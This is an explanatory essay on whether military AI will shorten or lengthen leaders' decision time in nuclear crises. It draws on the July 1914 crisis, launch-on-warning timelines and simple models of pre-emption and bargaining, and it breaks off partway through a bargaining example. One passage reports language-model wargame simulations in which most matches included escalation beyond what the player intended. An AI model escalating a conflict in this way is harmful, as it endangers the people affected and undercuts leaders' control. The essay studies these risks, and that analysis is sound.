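# Whether AI could lengthen rather than compress crisis decision time

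## Crisis decision time and the comparison with 1914

Crisis decision time is the time leaders have to deliberate between learning of a threat and losing an option they value. A president who learns of incoming missiles may have less than half an hour to use the weapons those missiles would destroy. A foreign minister who receives a 48-hour ultimatum has two days to negotiate. Shanahan (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders may have minutes to make nuclear decisions in some scenarios and days or weeks in others. Writers on nuclear risk generally want leaders to have more time, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, proposes in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear Use by Increasing Leadership Decision Time* that increasing decision time should be a policy goal in its own right.

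Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for much of the work done in this period, such as sorting sensor data and drawing up plans. Many writers expect this to leave leaders with less time, and some expect it to leave them with more. They disagree partly because they have different stretches of a crisis in mind. Christopher Ford, in *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time*, argues for counting from the first escalation, well before any warning of attack, through the period after an attack may have landed. By that measure, a tool that saves no time in the last half hour might still give leaders an extra week beforehand.

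### The railway comparison

The argument that AI will compress crisis decision time often starts with the railways of 1914. The historian Francis Gavin describes a version of the railway account in *Crisis Instability and Preemption* (2017) before criticizing it. In this version, railways let the European powers move mass armies to the front far faster than before, so a country that mobilized first gained a real advantage over one that waited. Each government knew that its rivals could gain this advantage, so waiting became dangerous, one mobilization gave rivals a reason to begin theirs, and the time for diplomacy shrank. According to the comparison, AI will have the same effect by speeding up warfare. If software can find targets and direct attacks faster than people can respond, a government that pauses to think may fear losing before it has decided anything, so it may strike early or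 hand decisions to machines.

The most famous version of the railway argument is the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that timetables "imposed" war on Europe's statesmen, which Ham recounts in *War by train timetable*. Gavin calls railways a "compressive" technology but holds that political rivalry caused the war, and historians have challenged much of the older account of July 1914. People still make the comparison despite these doubts. In 2023, Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, described the United States and China as being in a "classic pre-World War I situation" that AI made abnormal, as Tristan Bove reported in *Fortune* (2023). *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues, without the railway comparison, that AI speeds up combat, that the faster pace makes AI more necessary, and that people may eventually have to cede decisions because they can no longer assess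 the battlefield.

Others draw different lessons from 1914. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* blames overconfidence. It says that Germany's excellent railways helped convince its leaders they could beat France quickly, and that an apparent lead in AI might tempt a government in the same way. This argument is about expected victory, so it would hold even if leaders had plenty of time. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, used 1914 to argue for adopting AI. In Breaking Defense's *JAIC Chief Asks* (2020), he compared a force relying on traditional staff work against an AI-equipped enemy to cavalry charging machine guns. The analogy does not settle much by itself, since it can be used both to warn about military AI and to argue for buying it.

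### Warning, retaliation and escalation

Decision time begins with warning, which can be strategic or tactical. Strategic warning comes days to months ahead, from signs that a rival is preparing to attack. A burst of railway building towards a border is one such sign, and Gavin points out that no state could hide its railways. Tactical warning comes minutes or hours ahead, when an attack appears to be under way, such as when a satellite detects the heat of a missile launch. Tactical warning can be wrong. In September 1983 a Soviet system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.

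How much a tactical warning hurries a leader depends on what would survive the attack. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. The standard example is a missile submarine hidden at sea. A leader who trusts those submarines can wait for the facts, but one who doesn't may turn to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after sensors detect an attack and before it lands. For instance, a president might fire silo-based missiles while the warheads aimed at the silos are still in flight.

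Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, says that land-based missiles travel between Russia and the United States in under thirty minutes, and that US launch procedures take two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. That leaves less than 28 minutes to detect the attack, report it and decide on a launch of land-based missiles, or less than 18 for submarine missiles. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, writes that the time to decide could be less than 20 minutes. Higgins describes launch on warning as US policy, whereas Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, distinguishes the capability to launch on warning, which the United States and Russia have, from a policy of doing so, which critics allege.

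Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish two unintended forms. In accidental escalation, a state does something it never meant to do, perhaps because a weapon malfunctions. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts on purpose but unknowingly crosses a rival's red line, for example by bombing a regional command post without realizing that it also serves the rival's nuclear forces. Escalation can also reverse. *What is Escalation?* (2024), which models crises as sequences of events, describes the Crimea-Donbas crisis as intense at first, then easing once mediation began.

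Misperception, a false belief about a rival's actions, capabilities or intentions, can lead to escalation. Perkovich (2026) recounts that after border clashes with China in March 1969, Soviet leaders raised the alert level of their missile forces in the Far East for several days. A state may do this to prepare a launch, to show how seriously it takes the matter, or to protect its forces from a first strike. A Chinese official who correctly detected the alert could still have mistaken a protective measure for launch preparations.

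The closest parallel to the railways of 1914 is machine speed, which means interaction between automated systems too fast for a person to follow or interrupt. Two cyber-defence programs that automatically retaliated against each other would be an example. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* cites MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency project to detect and block cyberattacks automatically, which was revealed in a 2014 leak. If several combatants adopted automatic retaliation, a false alarm could escalate into full-scale war before anyone intervened.

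### Three claims that AI could add time

The counterargument contains three separate claims, about intelligence, verification and advice. Any one of them could be true while the others fail.

The intelligence claim is that AI will give leaders more information sooner, so that decision time starts earlier. Horowitz and colleagues observe that modern sensors produce more data than human operators can handle. Automated processing could give leaders nearly current information about where a rival's forces are, making them less likely to fear the worst, and a rival who knows this has less reason to attempt a surprise. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that recognizing a missile launch faster could "buy back time" lost to faster missiles. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, makes the same case for early warning, provided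 that governments understand the risks better than they do now.

Verification means checking that a rival is doing what it promised or claims to be doing, for example by counting missile launchers under a treaty or confirming during a standoff that tanks remain in their depots. Messmer thinks AI might help with treaty verification, and Shanahan lists arms control monitoring among its possible stabilizing uses. Verification could lengthen decision time by letting leaders put off a decision. A leader who can confirm that the other side has not mobilized gives up little by waiting another day, whereas the governments of 1914, on the railway account, felt unable to wait. But monitoring that reassures one government may also frighten the other. Shanahan warns that software able to locate mobile launchers and submerged submarines reliably would undermine confidence in second-strike capability and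 strengthen the incentive to strike first.

The advice claim concerns deliberation itself and rests on decision-support systems, software that gathers, sorts or interprets information, or proposes options, for a person who decides. A current example is Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026. According to *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026), it continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds, while people still select the targets. For nuclear crises, RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* proposes using AI to map millions of possible escalation routes, with their costs and risks, and argues that its value should not be judged by whether it can forecast which one will occur. An article in War on the Rocks imagines an algorithmic adviser that could counsel restraint by offering compelling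 evidence that a nuclear alert was false.

Such an adviser would not give leaders more time in a crisis. It would help only if they used it well, which is uncertain because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz gives the example of a driver who follows a map application off a bridge. An officer who defers too readily to software that reports an attack would presumably defer just as readily to software that wrongly dismisses a real attack as a false alarm.

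### Longer crises, faster analysis and usable time

Usable decision time is the part of decision time in which leaders understand the situation well enough to deliberate, rather than waiting or checking facts. A longer crisis does not necessarily provide more of it. Suppose a government learns of troop movements on Monday, needs until Thursday to establish whether they are an exercise, and must respond by Friday. It has four days of decision time, but only one is usable. Extending the crisis to two weeks would not help if the facts also took two weeks to arrive. Establishing the facts by Tuesday would triple the usable time without changing the deadline.

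July 1914 fits this pattern in at least one respect. Austria-Hungary debated for over three weeks before it issued its ultimatum to Serbia, so the crisis as a whole was not short. Gavin argues that soldiers now moved much faster, but the ability to assess and share information did not keep pace, and even allies often could not see what the others were doing. Well-informed leaders may waste time too. *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (Chatham House, 2022) notes that people in crises fall back on mental shortcuts and gut feeling. An extra ten minutes will not necessarily change that.

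AI could give leaders more time to decide in a crisis by establishing facts sooner, but checking its output also takes time. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, call the hope of gaining time in nuclear early warning an "illusion". They argue that even a system that has tested as highly accurate can produce a rare false detection. Because one such error could start a nuclear war, officers must examine each alarm, even though the system's workings are hard to explain and it may make mistakes that no person would make. If the software recognizes a launch three minutes sooner than analysts would, but officers need five additional minutes to verify the warning, the leader has two fewer minutes to decide.

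This objection is strongest for tactical warning. Participants in a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) worried more about AI output meant to support a rapid decision than about output that people can check without time pressure. For example, an analyst who reads an AI report of unusual activity at a missile base weeks before any attack can take an afternoon to check it.

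Where AI does save time, leaders still have to choose how to use that time. Richards and Arrington report that at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, an AI system produced military courses of action in less than a minute, and evaluators rated 97 percent of them viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of theirs were rated viable. The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, since its vendor had cleaned and organized the data beforehand, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. Even so, a commander with such a tool gains about 18 minutes, and could use them to question the plan's assumptions and ask for alternatives, or could give the order that much earlier.

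Military doctrine often favours giving orders sooner. Groen wanted AI to create "tempo", an idea Breaking Defense explains through the "OODA loop" of the US Air Force officer John Boyd. In that loop, each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and the side that completes the cycle faster leaves its opponent responding to a situation that no longer exists. Higgins instead wants to use much the same technology to gain more time for informed decisions. Which result AI produces depends partly on the rival. Horowitz and colleagues suggest in a footnote that automation which speeds up one side's actions could strengthen deterrence and give its leaders more time, but do harm once both sides react at machine speed. The result also depends partly on superiors. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish an inherent scarcity of time, such as the limit set by a missile's flight, from an induced scarcity,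 which commanders create when they expect people to keep up with the software.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Historical cases can show what leaders did with their time when war was a real prospect, but they involve older technology. Theory can identify the conditions under which faster analysis leads to restraint or to haste, but not how often those conditions hold. Technical tests measure how well a system detects a launch or counts vehicles, not what a leader does with the result. Experiments that put people in the leader's position can reveal automation bias directly, although no participant believes that cities are at stake.

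Simulations with language models can generate far more crises than history has supplied. In the simulations reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), about 86 percent of matches included an accident, meaning an escalation beyond what a player intended. These results are evidence of how the models behave, and only indirectly of how presidents would. Systems already in use show how people and automation fail together under real pressure, though mostly in settings where an error does far less harm than a nuclear war would.

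No nuclear crisis has yet been fought with modern AI. Horowitz concludes that one can argue logically for both sides and that no empirical evidence yet exists to decide between them. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that there is also little real-world data on nuclear war from which to train the software. Paul Scharre, who co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, told Breaking Defense (2025) that an early-warning system might predict events accurately in peacetime, so that its operators come to trust it, and then go wrong in a crisis unlike anything in its training data.

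## How time and information were used in July 1914

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Officers in Serbian military intelligence had armed and trained the conspirators. Austria-Hungary wanted to punish Serbia and was allied with Germany. Russia saw itself as Serbia's protector and was allied with France. Britain was friendly with France and Russia but had made no binding promise to fight for them. Germany declared war on Russia 34 days after the shooting, and by 4 August all five powers were at war.

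The idea that leaders ran out of time because railways let armies mobilize faster than diplomats could negotiate fits the last three days of the crisis fairly well, but not the month before them.

### The deadlines and who set them

| Date | Event | Time it left |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June | Princip kills the archduke | No deadline |
| 5–6 July | Germany promises to support Austria-Hungary | No deadline; Vienna chooses when to act |
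| 23 July | Austria-Hungary sends Serbia an ultimatum | 48 hours |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia | No stated deadline for the other powers |
| 30 July | Russia orders general mobilization | No stated deadline, but Germany's war plan assumed a slow Russian start |
| 31 July | Germany demands that Russia stop mobilizing | 12 hours |
| 1 August | Germany declares war on Russia | None |

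Twenty-five of the 34 days had passed before Serbia received the ultimatum. Some of the delay came from real disagreement, as the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, opposed war until mid-July. But the Austrian government also waited on purpose. Rauchensteiner, in *The First World War*, writes that the Austrians agreed on the ultimatum on 7 July and had it essentially ready by 12 July. They held it back because the French president, Raymond Poincaré, was about to visit St Petersburg, where he and the Russians could have planned a response face to face. Rauchensteiner adds that they set delivery for 6 p.m. on 23 July to allow for a change of about an hour in the French departure time.

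Because of this secrecy, Russia and France lost most of July as time to decide. According to LibreTexts' *The July Crisis*, Vienna's pretence of calm had reassured the Russians, which made the ultimatum more of a shock. Russian ministers decided on 24 July to ask for a longer time limit, and Vienna refused.

Serbia could do little with its 48 hours either. In *Beginning the Great War* (Levy, Mulligan and colleagues, 2014), the historian John Röhl points out that Vienna had told its envoy in Belgrade as early as 7 July to break off relations whatever the Serbs replied.

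No railway timetable required the 48-hour limit, but the 12-hour limit of 31 July had a military reason. The Open University's *What was the Schlieffen Plan* explains that Germany meant to defeat France in about six weeks while Russia was still assembling its army, so each day of Russian mobilization made the plan less likely to work. The French felt similar pressure. Herwig (2011), in *“Military Doomsday Machine”?*, cites the French chief of staff, Joseph Joffre, warning his government on 31 July that France would lose 15 to 20 kilometres of territory for every 24 hours of delay. Even so, Berlin chose to issue an ultimatum and chose its length.

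The slow pace of July 1914 may have made it harder for third countries to contain the conflict. The historian Thomas Otte thinks the other powers would have tolerated a quick, limited strike, such as an occupation of Belgrade followed by political demands. Romania's prime minister said on 24 July that Austria-Hungary would have had Europe's sympathy if it had acted straight after the murder. By the time it acted, much of that sympathy had gone. Mulligan likewise thinks a fast and very limited attack might have kept the war local.

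### Grey and the Balkan precedent

Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, had more warning than the Russians but did little with it. During the Balkan Wars of 1912–13 he had hosted a conference of ambassadors in London, and the great powers had stayed at peace. On 9 July 1914 he told the German ambassador, Prince Lichnowsky, that he would follow the same policy again, and more closely as the danger grew. In practice, he waited until the crisis became acute and then proposed another conference.

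Reports reached Grey throughout the wait. A dispatch from Vienna that arrived on 9 July quoted the Russian ambassador there as saying that Russia would have to fight if Austria attacked Serbia. On 15 July Grey heard that a "menacing note" was being prepared. The next day his ambassador in Vienna warned that Austria would use force unless Serbia gave in at once, and on 18 July the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, warned that an ultimatum might lead Russia to take military precautions. On 20 July Lichnowsky reported that Grey was still optimistic.

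On 25 July Grey proposed mediation by four powers, and the next day he proposed a full conference. He believed the ambassadors could start work at a day's notice, although the powers had needed three weeks to agree to the conference of 1912. Berlin refused, and Rauchensteiner quotes its objection to putting Austria "before a European court".

The precedent was also weaker than Grey thought. In the earlier Balkan crises Russia had backed down, avoided committing itself or lost interest, and the London conference got much of the credit. By 1914 the tsar had dismissed Vladimir Kokovtsov, the prime minister who had argued for caution. Grey's ambassador in St Petersburg, George Buchanan, had reported in March that the tsar and most of his advisers wanted a firmer policy. Austria-Hungary felt weaker and had come to resent the London conference. The earlier meetings had dealt with wars already under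 way between smaller states, but Grey's proposed conference would have had to stop a great power from starting a war.

Grey's plan also used up time. He treated Austrian and Russian mobilization as almost inevitable and asked only that the armies not cross a frontier. Because Germany's plan depended on attacking before Russia was ready, accepting Russian mobilization gave up most of the days a conference would have needed. Young, in *Ambassador George Buchanan and the July Crisis*, reports that some analysts think Buchanan sincerely tried to restrain Russia and that his own government undercut him by accepting mobilization too easily. Others judge Buchanan more harshly.

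Historians who defend Grey reply that he could not have known how different this crisis was, since Vienna and Berlin hid their plans. An intercepted copy of the draft ultimatum on 12 July would have given him eleven extra days. It might have startled him into using them, but he already had much of the substance from his own diplomats and had fitted it into the pattern of 1912. He probably needed someone to list the differences between the two crises more than he needed another report. Decision-support software could do that, but it could also repeat Grey's mistake, because a system that had learned from the four Balkan crises since 1908 would have found that all of them ended without a general war.

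### The Kaiser's proposal to halt in Belgrade

Serbia accepted most of the Austrian demands on 25 July. Kaiser Wilhelm II read the reply on the morning of 28 July and wrote that it was a great moral success for Vienna and that with it "every reason for war drops away". He suggested that Austria occupy Belgrade, which lay just across the border, and hold it as security while the powers negotiated. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia by telegram that same morning.

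The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not send the Kaiser's proposal to Vienna until late that evening, although the telegraph could have carried it by lunchtime. He also altered it and told his ambassador to avoid giving the impression that Germany wanted to hold Austria back. Levy argues that Bethmann delayed because, at that stage, he preferred a local war to a peaceful settlement and would even have accepted a continental war, as long as Britain stayed out.

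On the evening of 29 July Bethmann learned from Lichnowsky that Britain would fight if Germany went to war with France. He reversed himself within hours, sent Vienna a flurry of telegrams urging it to accept the halt in Belgrade, and at one point threatened to abandon his ally. But Austria was already at war with Serbia, and Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, was giving Vienna the opposite advice. *The 1914 Case* (Holsti, 1965) quotes his wire, which told the Austrians to stand firm and mobilize against Russia at once.

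Then the Kaiser himself lost interest in the proposal. On 30 July he learned from a telegram from Tsar Nicholas II that Russia had been taking military measures for five days. He refused to mediate any further, complaining that the tsar had "secretly mobilized behind my back". The news was accurate and had travelled quickly, but it damaged the proposal more than any delay did.

Bethmann's reversal is probably the best evidence from July 1914 that information could change a decision. If he had received the same information before 23 July, he might have restrained Vienna while it was still possible. Röhl describes a similar case in December 1912, when London warned Lichnowsky that Britain was unlikely to stand aside from a general war. Germany withdrew the support it had promised Austria-Hungary, and Austria-Hungary did not attack Serbia. Otte puts less weight on the German deliberations of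 that month, which he thinks were poorly coordinated and led to no systematic preparation for war.

Applying this to 1914 raises two difficulties. First, the British cabinet had not yet decided what it would do, and Levy notes that Grey himself was not confident of persuading it. Spies or software could have reported that uncertainty, but not a decision the cabinet had yet to make. Second, Bethmann may already have expected Britain to enter the war if Germany attacked France or Belgium. According to Otte, Bethmann's conversation with the Bavarian envoy four days before the assassination shows that he did. Levy tentatively suggests a compromise, in which German leaders knew that Britain would not let France be crushed but thought it would arrive too late to matter.

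### The telegram of 1 August

The last information failure began with an ambassador's report of a conversation. Lichnowsky telegraphed Berlin at 11:14 a.m. on 1 August that Grey had apparently offered British neutrality if Germany did not attack France, according to The Gazette's *World War 1*. The Kaiser was delighted and wanted to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke told him this was impossible because nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. Later that day King George V telegraphed a correction. According to The Gazette, it meant that Britain would stay neutral only if Germany attacked neither France nor Russia.

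Historians disagree about whether this was a simple misunderstanding. Lichnowsky badly wanted to keep Britain out of the war and may have heard what he hoped to hear, or Grey may have been exploring an offer that he then dropped. The Italian historian Luigi Albertini denied that there had been any misunderstanding.

A direct line between Grey and the Kaiser, or an agreed written record of the conversation, would have cleared up the misunderstanding in minutes. This would have spared the Kaiser several hours of false hope, but Germany would still have gone ahead with its only plan. Even a genuine offer might have failed, because Germany had abandoned all its alternative plans by the autumn of 1913, as The Open University notes. By then, the Kaiser had arguably lost the chance to choose a war in the east alone. A second plan, prepared in peacetime, would have helped him more than faster communication.

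Berlin also had grounds to doubt what Grey told it. *Origins of WWI* (2015) recounts that Britain agreed in the spring of 1914 to hold naval talks with Russia. German intelligence found out almost immediately, and when the Germans asked Grey about the talks, he denied they were taking place. This intelligence success left Germany less able to believe British assurances a few months later.

### Drift or deliberate choice

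David Lloyd George, a British cabinet minister in 1914 and later wartime prime minister, wrote in his memoirs that the nations had "slithered over the brink". If he was right, more time might well have saved them, because leaders who are drifting into war unintentionally can change course if they notice early enough. Kissinger said in 1976 that nation after nation "slid" into that war. He later compared US-Chinese rivalry with 1914, in a comparison that also involved AI.

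Herwig thinks the timetable argument is wrong. He and ten other scholars looked at who made the decision in each country, and found groups of roughly five to ten people who knew they were risking a larger war. German leaders feared that Russian rearmament would leave their country surrounded by a stronger coalition. Austro-Hungarian leaders feared irreversible decline, and Russian leaders feared that Russia would lose its standing as a great power if it abandoned Serbia. Herwig grants that mobilization was critical but says the timetable argument gets the order of events backwards, since the generals had pleaded for action without result until the politicians decided on war. He has also criticized Christopher Clark's description of the leaders as "sleepwalkers", arguing that it makes everyone equally guilty.

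Herwig's evidence rules out the strongest version of the drift account, but it allows for mistakes. He lists misinformation, weak nerves and misjudged intentions among the things that shaped these choices, and both the Kaiser and the tsar rejected war until their advisers persuaded them otherwise. In his summary, the system worked as intended but had effects nobody expected. Otte, who also rejects Lloyd George's version, thinks the Germans had no real plan in July and calls them "criminally stupid" rather than criminal in intent. A deliberate choice can still rest on a false belief about what a rival will do or about the harm in waiting another day.

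Ole Holsti, a political scientist then at Stanford, tried to measure how leaders felt about time. He coded messages between top officials in the five main powers and divided the period from 27 June to 4 August into twelve parts, each with about the same volume of documents. For each part, he counted how often officials treated time as a factor in their decisions. He then ranked the parts by this count and compared those before 29 July with those from that date on. References to time increased as the crisis got worse, as Holsti had predicted.

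That result alone does not show that leaders exaggerated the pressure, because by 29 July they had real deadlines. Officials may also cite a lack of time to justify what they already wanted to do, although Holsti found that documents meant only for internal use showed much the same pattern as the rest. He also observed that in the last week leaders increasingly believed their enemies could, and intended to, launch a sudden attack that would destroy their ability to retaliate, though no country in 1914 could do this. Holsti concluded that having weapons that allow a government to wait is not enough to make it wait. Its leaders must also think that waiting is better than acting at once, and believe that their rivals think so too.

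Fear may have distorted the messages as well. *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises* (Winter, 2003) describes studies that compared what British and German officials and newspapers said in 1914 with how each side reported those statements. Each side's summaries exaggerated the other's desire for power and played down its own, and the gap widened as the crisis went on. A leader who read only the summaries would have felt more threatened than one who read the originals. Modern leaders also rely on summaries, and software now writes some of them, so its designers could test for this distortion.

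### Faster messages and slower institutions

The telegraph had already sped up diplomacy by 1914, which makes it a closer precedent for AI-assisted intelligence than the railway. Its record is mixed. In 1812 the United States declared war on Britain two days after London had announced that it would suspend the trade restrictions at the centre of the dispute. A working cable would at least have given Congress that news. In the *Trent* affair of 1861, a US warship seized two Confederate envoys from a British mail steamer. There was no working transatlantic cable, so both governments had weeks to calm down before Washington released the men, and the delay probably helped.

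Nickles, in *Under the Wire*, finds that the faster pace of disputes led statesmen to make more emotional decisions, and that public opinion often pushed towards war when a crisis developed quickly. But a Publishers Weekly review of the book notes his conclusion that the telegraph did not always take away the independence of diplomats abroad. Stephen Kern, in *The Culture of Time and Space* (1983), argues that diplomacy failed in 1914 partly because diplomats could not cope with the volume and speed of electronic messages.

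On 29 July the tsar approved Russia's general mobilization, then withdrew the order after receiving a conciliatory telegram from the Kaiser. The next day Sazonov and a general talked him into giving it again. Sazonov then told the chief of staff that he could now smash his telephone and disappear for the rest of the day, so that the tsar could not change his mind again. In Vienna the chief of staff ordered mobilization a day early in case his emperor also had second thoughts. These men had fast communications and saw them as a danger to their plans. Subordinates who want the matter closed could likewise resist any tool that gives a leader more chances to reconsider.

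Gavin blames a lack of institutions more than the messages themselves. He argues that Europe in 1914 was "under-institutionalized" because it had no equivalent of the United Nations where rivals could talk, of NATO where allies could coordinate their plans, or of a national security council where ministers and generals could agree on one policy. He thinks better institutions might have kept the underlying disputes from becoming a world war, even if they did not resolve them. Coordination sometimes failed both between allies and within governments. According to Herwig, Italy's chief of staff did not know the terms of his country's alliance and offered the Austrians troops as late as April 1914, but Italy stayed neutral when war came. When Russian ministers asked the tsar to approve mobilizing the Black Sea fleet, he added "and Baltic" by hand, and Holsti notes that none of them pointed out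 that this would be a hostile act towards Germany.

A modern staff, with or without AI, should catch errors like these. Gavin's argument is less convincing about rivals. Grey's conference was the kind of forum Gavin says Europe lacked. It had met the year before, but this time Germany and Austria-Hungary refused to attend because they expected to lose there.

Gavin also doubts that railways are a good model for newer technologies. He was writing about cyber weapons, but much of his argument applies to military software generally. In 1914 a mobilization was visible, everyone knew whose it was, and it was very hard to change once it had started. Software is easy to hide and quick to alter, so a government today might know less about what its rival had set in motion. It might also have far less time than governments had in 1914, when they set deadlines in hours and nothing happened at machine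 speed.

### Causes that information could and could not reach

Earlier detection of Vienna's plans could have given Russia and France most of the eleven days between the draft ultimatum and its delivery. Better knowledge of British thinking might have made Bethmann cautious sooner. Accurate assessments of what an enemy could do in its first days of mobilization might have eased the fear of a crippling blow, which Holsti found grew in the final week. None of this would have guaranteed restraint, since Russia might have used its extra days to mobilize earlier.

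Levy writes that leaders in Vienna and Berlin saw the assassination as an opportunity for war, preferably one confined to the Balkans, and were willing to risk a larger one. More information about the danger might not have changed their minds much. Erich von Falkenhayn, the German war minister, said on 4 August that even if Germany went under, "still it was beautiful". An earlier study that Holsti cites found German leaders fully aware that they could not win a war on two fronts. That fits poorly with the claim that overconfidence in their railways misled them.

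Better intelligence could even have increased Germany's fear of later weakness. Russia planned to enlarge its army by 40 percent by 1917, and German leaders reasonably concluded that they could not count on winning after that. Russia also could not convincingly promise never to use the larger army, which theorists call a commitment problem. Bethmann admitted privately in 1918 that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense", and recalled the generals' claim that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but would not be able to in two years.

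The Hamburg banker Max Warburg read the trend differently. A week before the assassination, according to Herwig, he advised the Kaiser to wait because Germany was growing stronger with every year of peace. Warburg was thinking of the economy, while the generals were thinking of the army, and both had good figures to support their views. A better forecast might have strengthened Warburg's case, but the Kaiser would still have had to decide whether economic or military strength mattered more.

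## Theoretical arguments for longer and shorter decision time

Max Warburg and the German generals disagreed about what Germany would lose by waiting. Leaders in any crisis have to ask both what they would lose by waiting and what they might learn in the meantime. Simple arithmetic helps to separate the cases in which AI would give them more time from those in which it would hurry them.

### A time budget

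Before a leader can decide anything, sensors have to detect the threat, analysts have to assess it, and someone has to pass on the news. The armed forces then need time to carry out the order. Decision time is what remains of the window before an option disappears:

decision time = window − (detection + assessment + communication + execution)

In a hypothetical case, a missile will destroy a country's silos 25 minutes after launch. Detection takes 2 minutes, assessment 8, communication 3 and execution 5, so the leader has 25 − (2 + 8 + 3 + 5) = 7 minutes to decide. Software that halves the assessment time raises this to 11 minutes. If the rival then fields a missile that arrives 10 minutes sooner, the leader has 1 minute.

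| Invented case | Window | Detection | Assessment | Communication | Execution | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| AI halves assessment | 25 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| AI halves assessment, then officers repeat it by hand | 25 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| AI halves assessment, missile arrives 10 minutes sooner | 15 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| No AI, missile arrives 10 minutes sooner | 15 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 | None (3 minutes short) |

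Whether AI has helped the leader who is left with 1 minute depends on why the rival built the faster missile. If the rival was going to build it anyway, the software has helped, though only by improving a hopeless position to a very bad one. If the rival built it in response to the software, the leader has lost 6 of the original 7 minutes because of AI. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation worries about a similar race, in which governments that use AI for early detection also rush to automate and speed up their responses.

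Faster analysis can also save at most 13 minutes in this example, which is the total time spent on detection, assessment and communication. It cannot lengthen the missile's flight time.

The time available to decide depends on the option, however. The 25-minute deadline applies to silo-based missiles but not to hidden submarines, so a government might gain more decision time by making its submarines quieter than by improving its software.

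The formula also assumes that each stage finishes before the next begins. In practice a president can start talking to advisers while analysts are still checking the data. This adds minutes of discussion, but not all of them are usable decision time, because nobody yet knows whether the attack is real.

### When striking first looks better than waiting

How much the minutes matter depends on what a leader expects to lose by letting them pass. A simple model of pre-emption, which means striking a rival who seems about to attack, makes this clearer. Let p be the leader's estimate of the probability that the rival will attack. If the attack is coming, striking first avoids a loss of S, perhaps by destroying some of the rival's missiles on the ground. If it is not coming, striking first starts an unneeded war at a cost of W. On average, striking first is better only if

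p × S > (1 − p) × W

which is the same as

p > W / (S + W)

Suppose W is 180 and S is 20. The threshold is 180/200, or 0.90, so the leader should hold fire unless an attack is more than 90 percent likely. If S rises to 60, the threshold falls to 180/240, or 0.75. A leader who thinks an attack is 80 percent likely would wait when S is 20 and strike when S is 60, even though the rival's plans are the same.

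AI that clarifies a rival's intentions changes the leader's estimate, p. For example, if software detects that the rival's troop movements closely match last year's exercise, p might drop from 0.8 to 0.3. That is far below either threshold, so the crisis would calm down.

AI that finds hidden missiles changes S for both countries. The country with the software can destroy more by striking first, and its rival expects to lose more by waiting, so both thresholds fall. Each government can work out that the other is now closer to striking, which is a reason to raise its own estimate of p. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. This fear can start even if the government that bought the software wanted it only for defence.

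In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz doubts that AI will thoroughly expose hidden forces. He argues that an attacker would have to continuously track every mobile launcher across a large country and pass the locations to its weapons, and the launchers may move before the weapons arrive. At sea, small underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly, and tracking submarines would take a great many sensors. He grants that the danger would grow if algorithms, batteries and communications improved faster than most experts expect.

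These obstacles would reassure a well-informed rival, but S is the loss that leaders expect, and they may overestimate it. The World Economic Forum (2018) imagined a system that combined drone feeds, satellite data and social media posts into a complete picture of a country's defences. Such a system might convince an adversary that a strike could destroy its ability to retaliate, whether or not anyone could carry out that strike. Holsti identified the same unfounded fear in the last week of July 1914.

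Better information about intentions does not always calm a crisis either. The Kaiser gave up on mediation after receiving accurate news about Russian military measures. In this model, a leader who starts with p at 0.3 and a threshold of 0.90 never strikes. With perfect knowledge of the rival's plans, that leader would strike in the three cases out of ten when an attack really was coming. A leader who starts at 0.95 would strike every time without that knowledge and 95 times in 100 with it. Perfect intelligence would therefore prevent unneeded wars, but it would make the first leader more likely to strike and the second less likely.

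The model also assumes that the leader must strike now or not at all. Waiting ten minutes is better than either choice if the leader can still strike afterward and new evidence arrives that could move p across the threshold. Four extra minutes could be extremely valuable if a second satellite is about to pass over the launch site, but if no new evidence is coming, the leader can probably do little with them except review the same report.

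### Private information and commitment problems

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries fight at all. War destroys things both sides value, so there should usually be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting.

Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. Country A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each country 10. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 is better than war for both.

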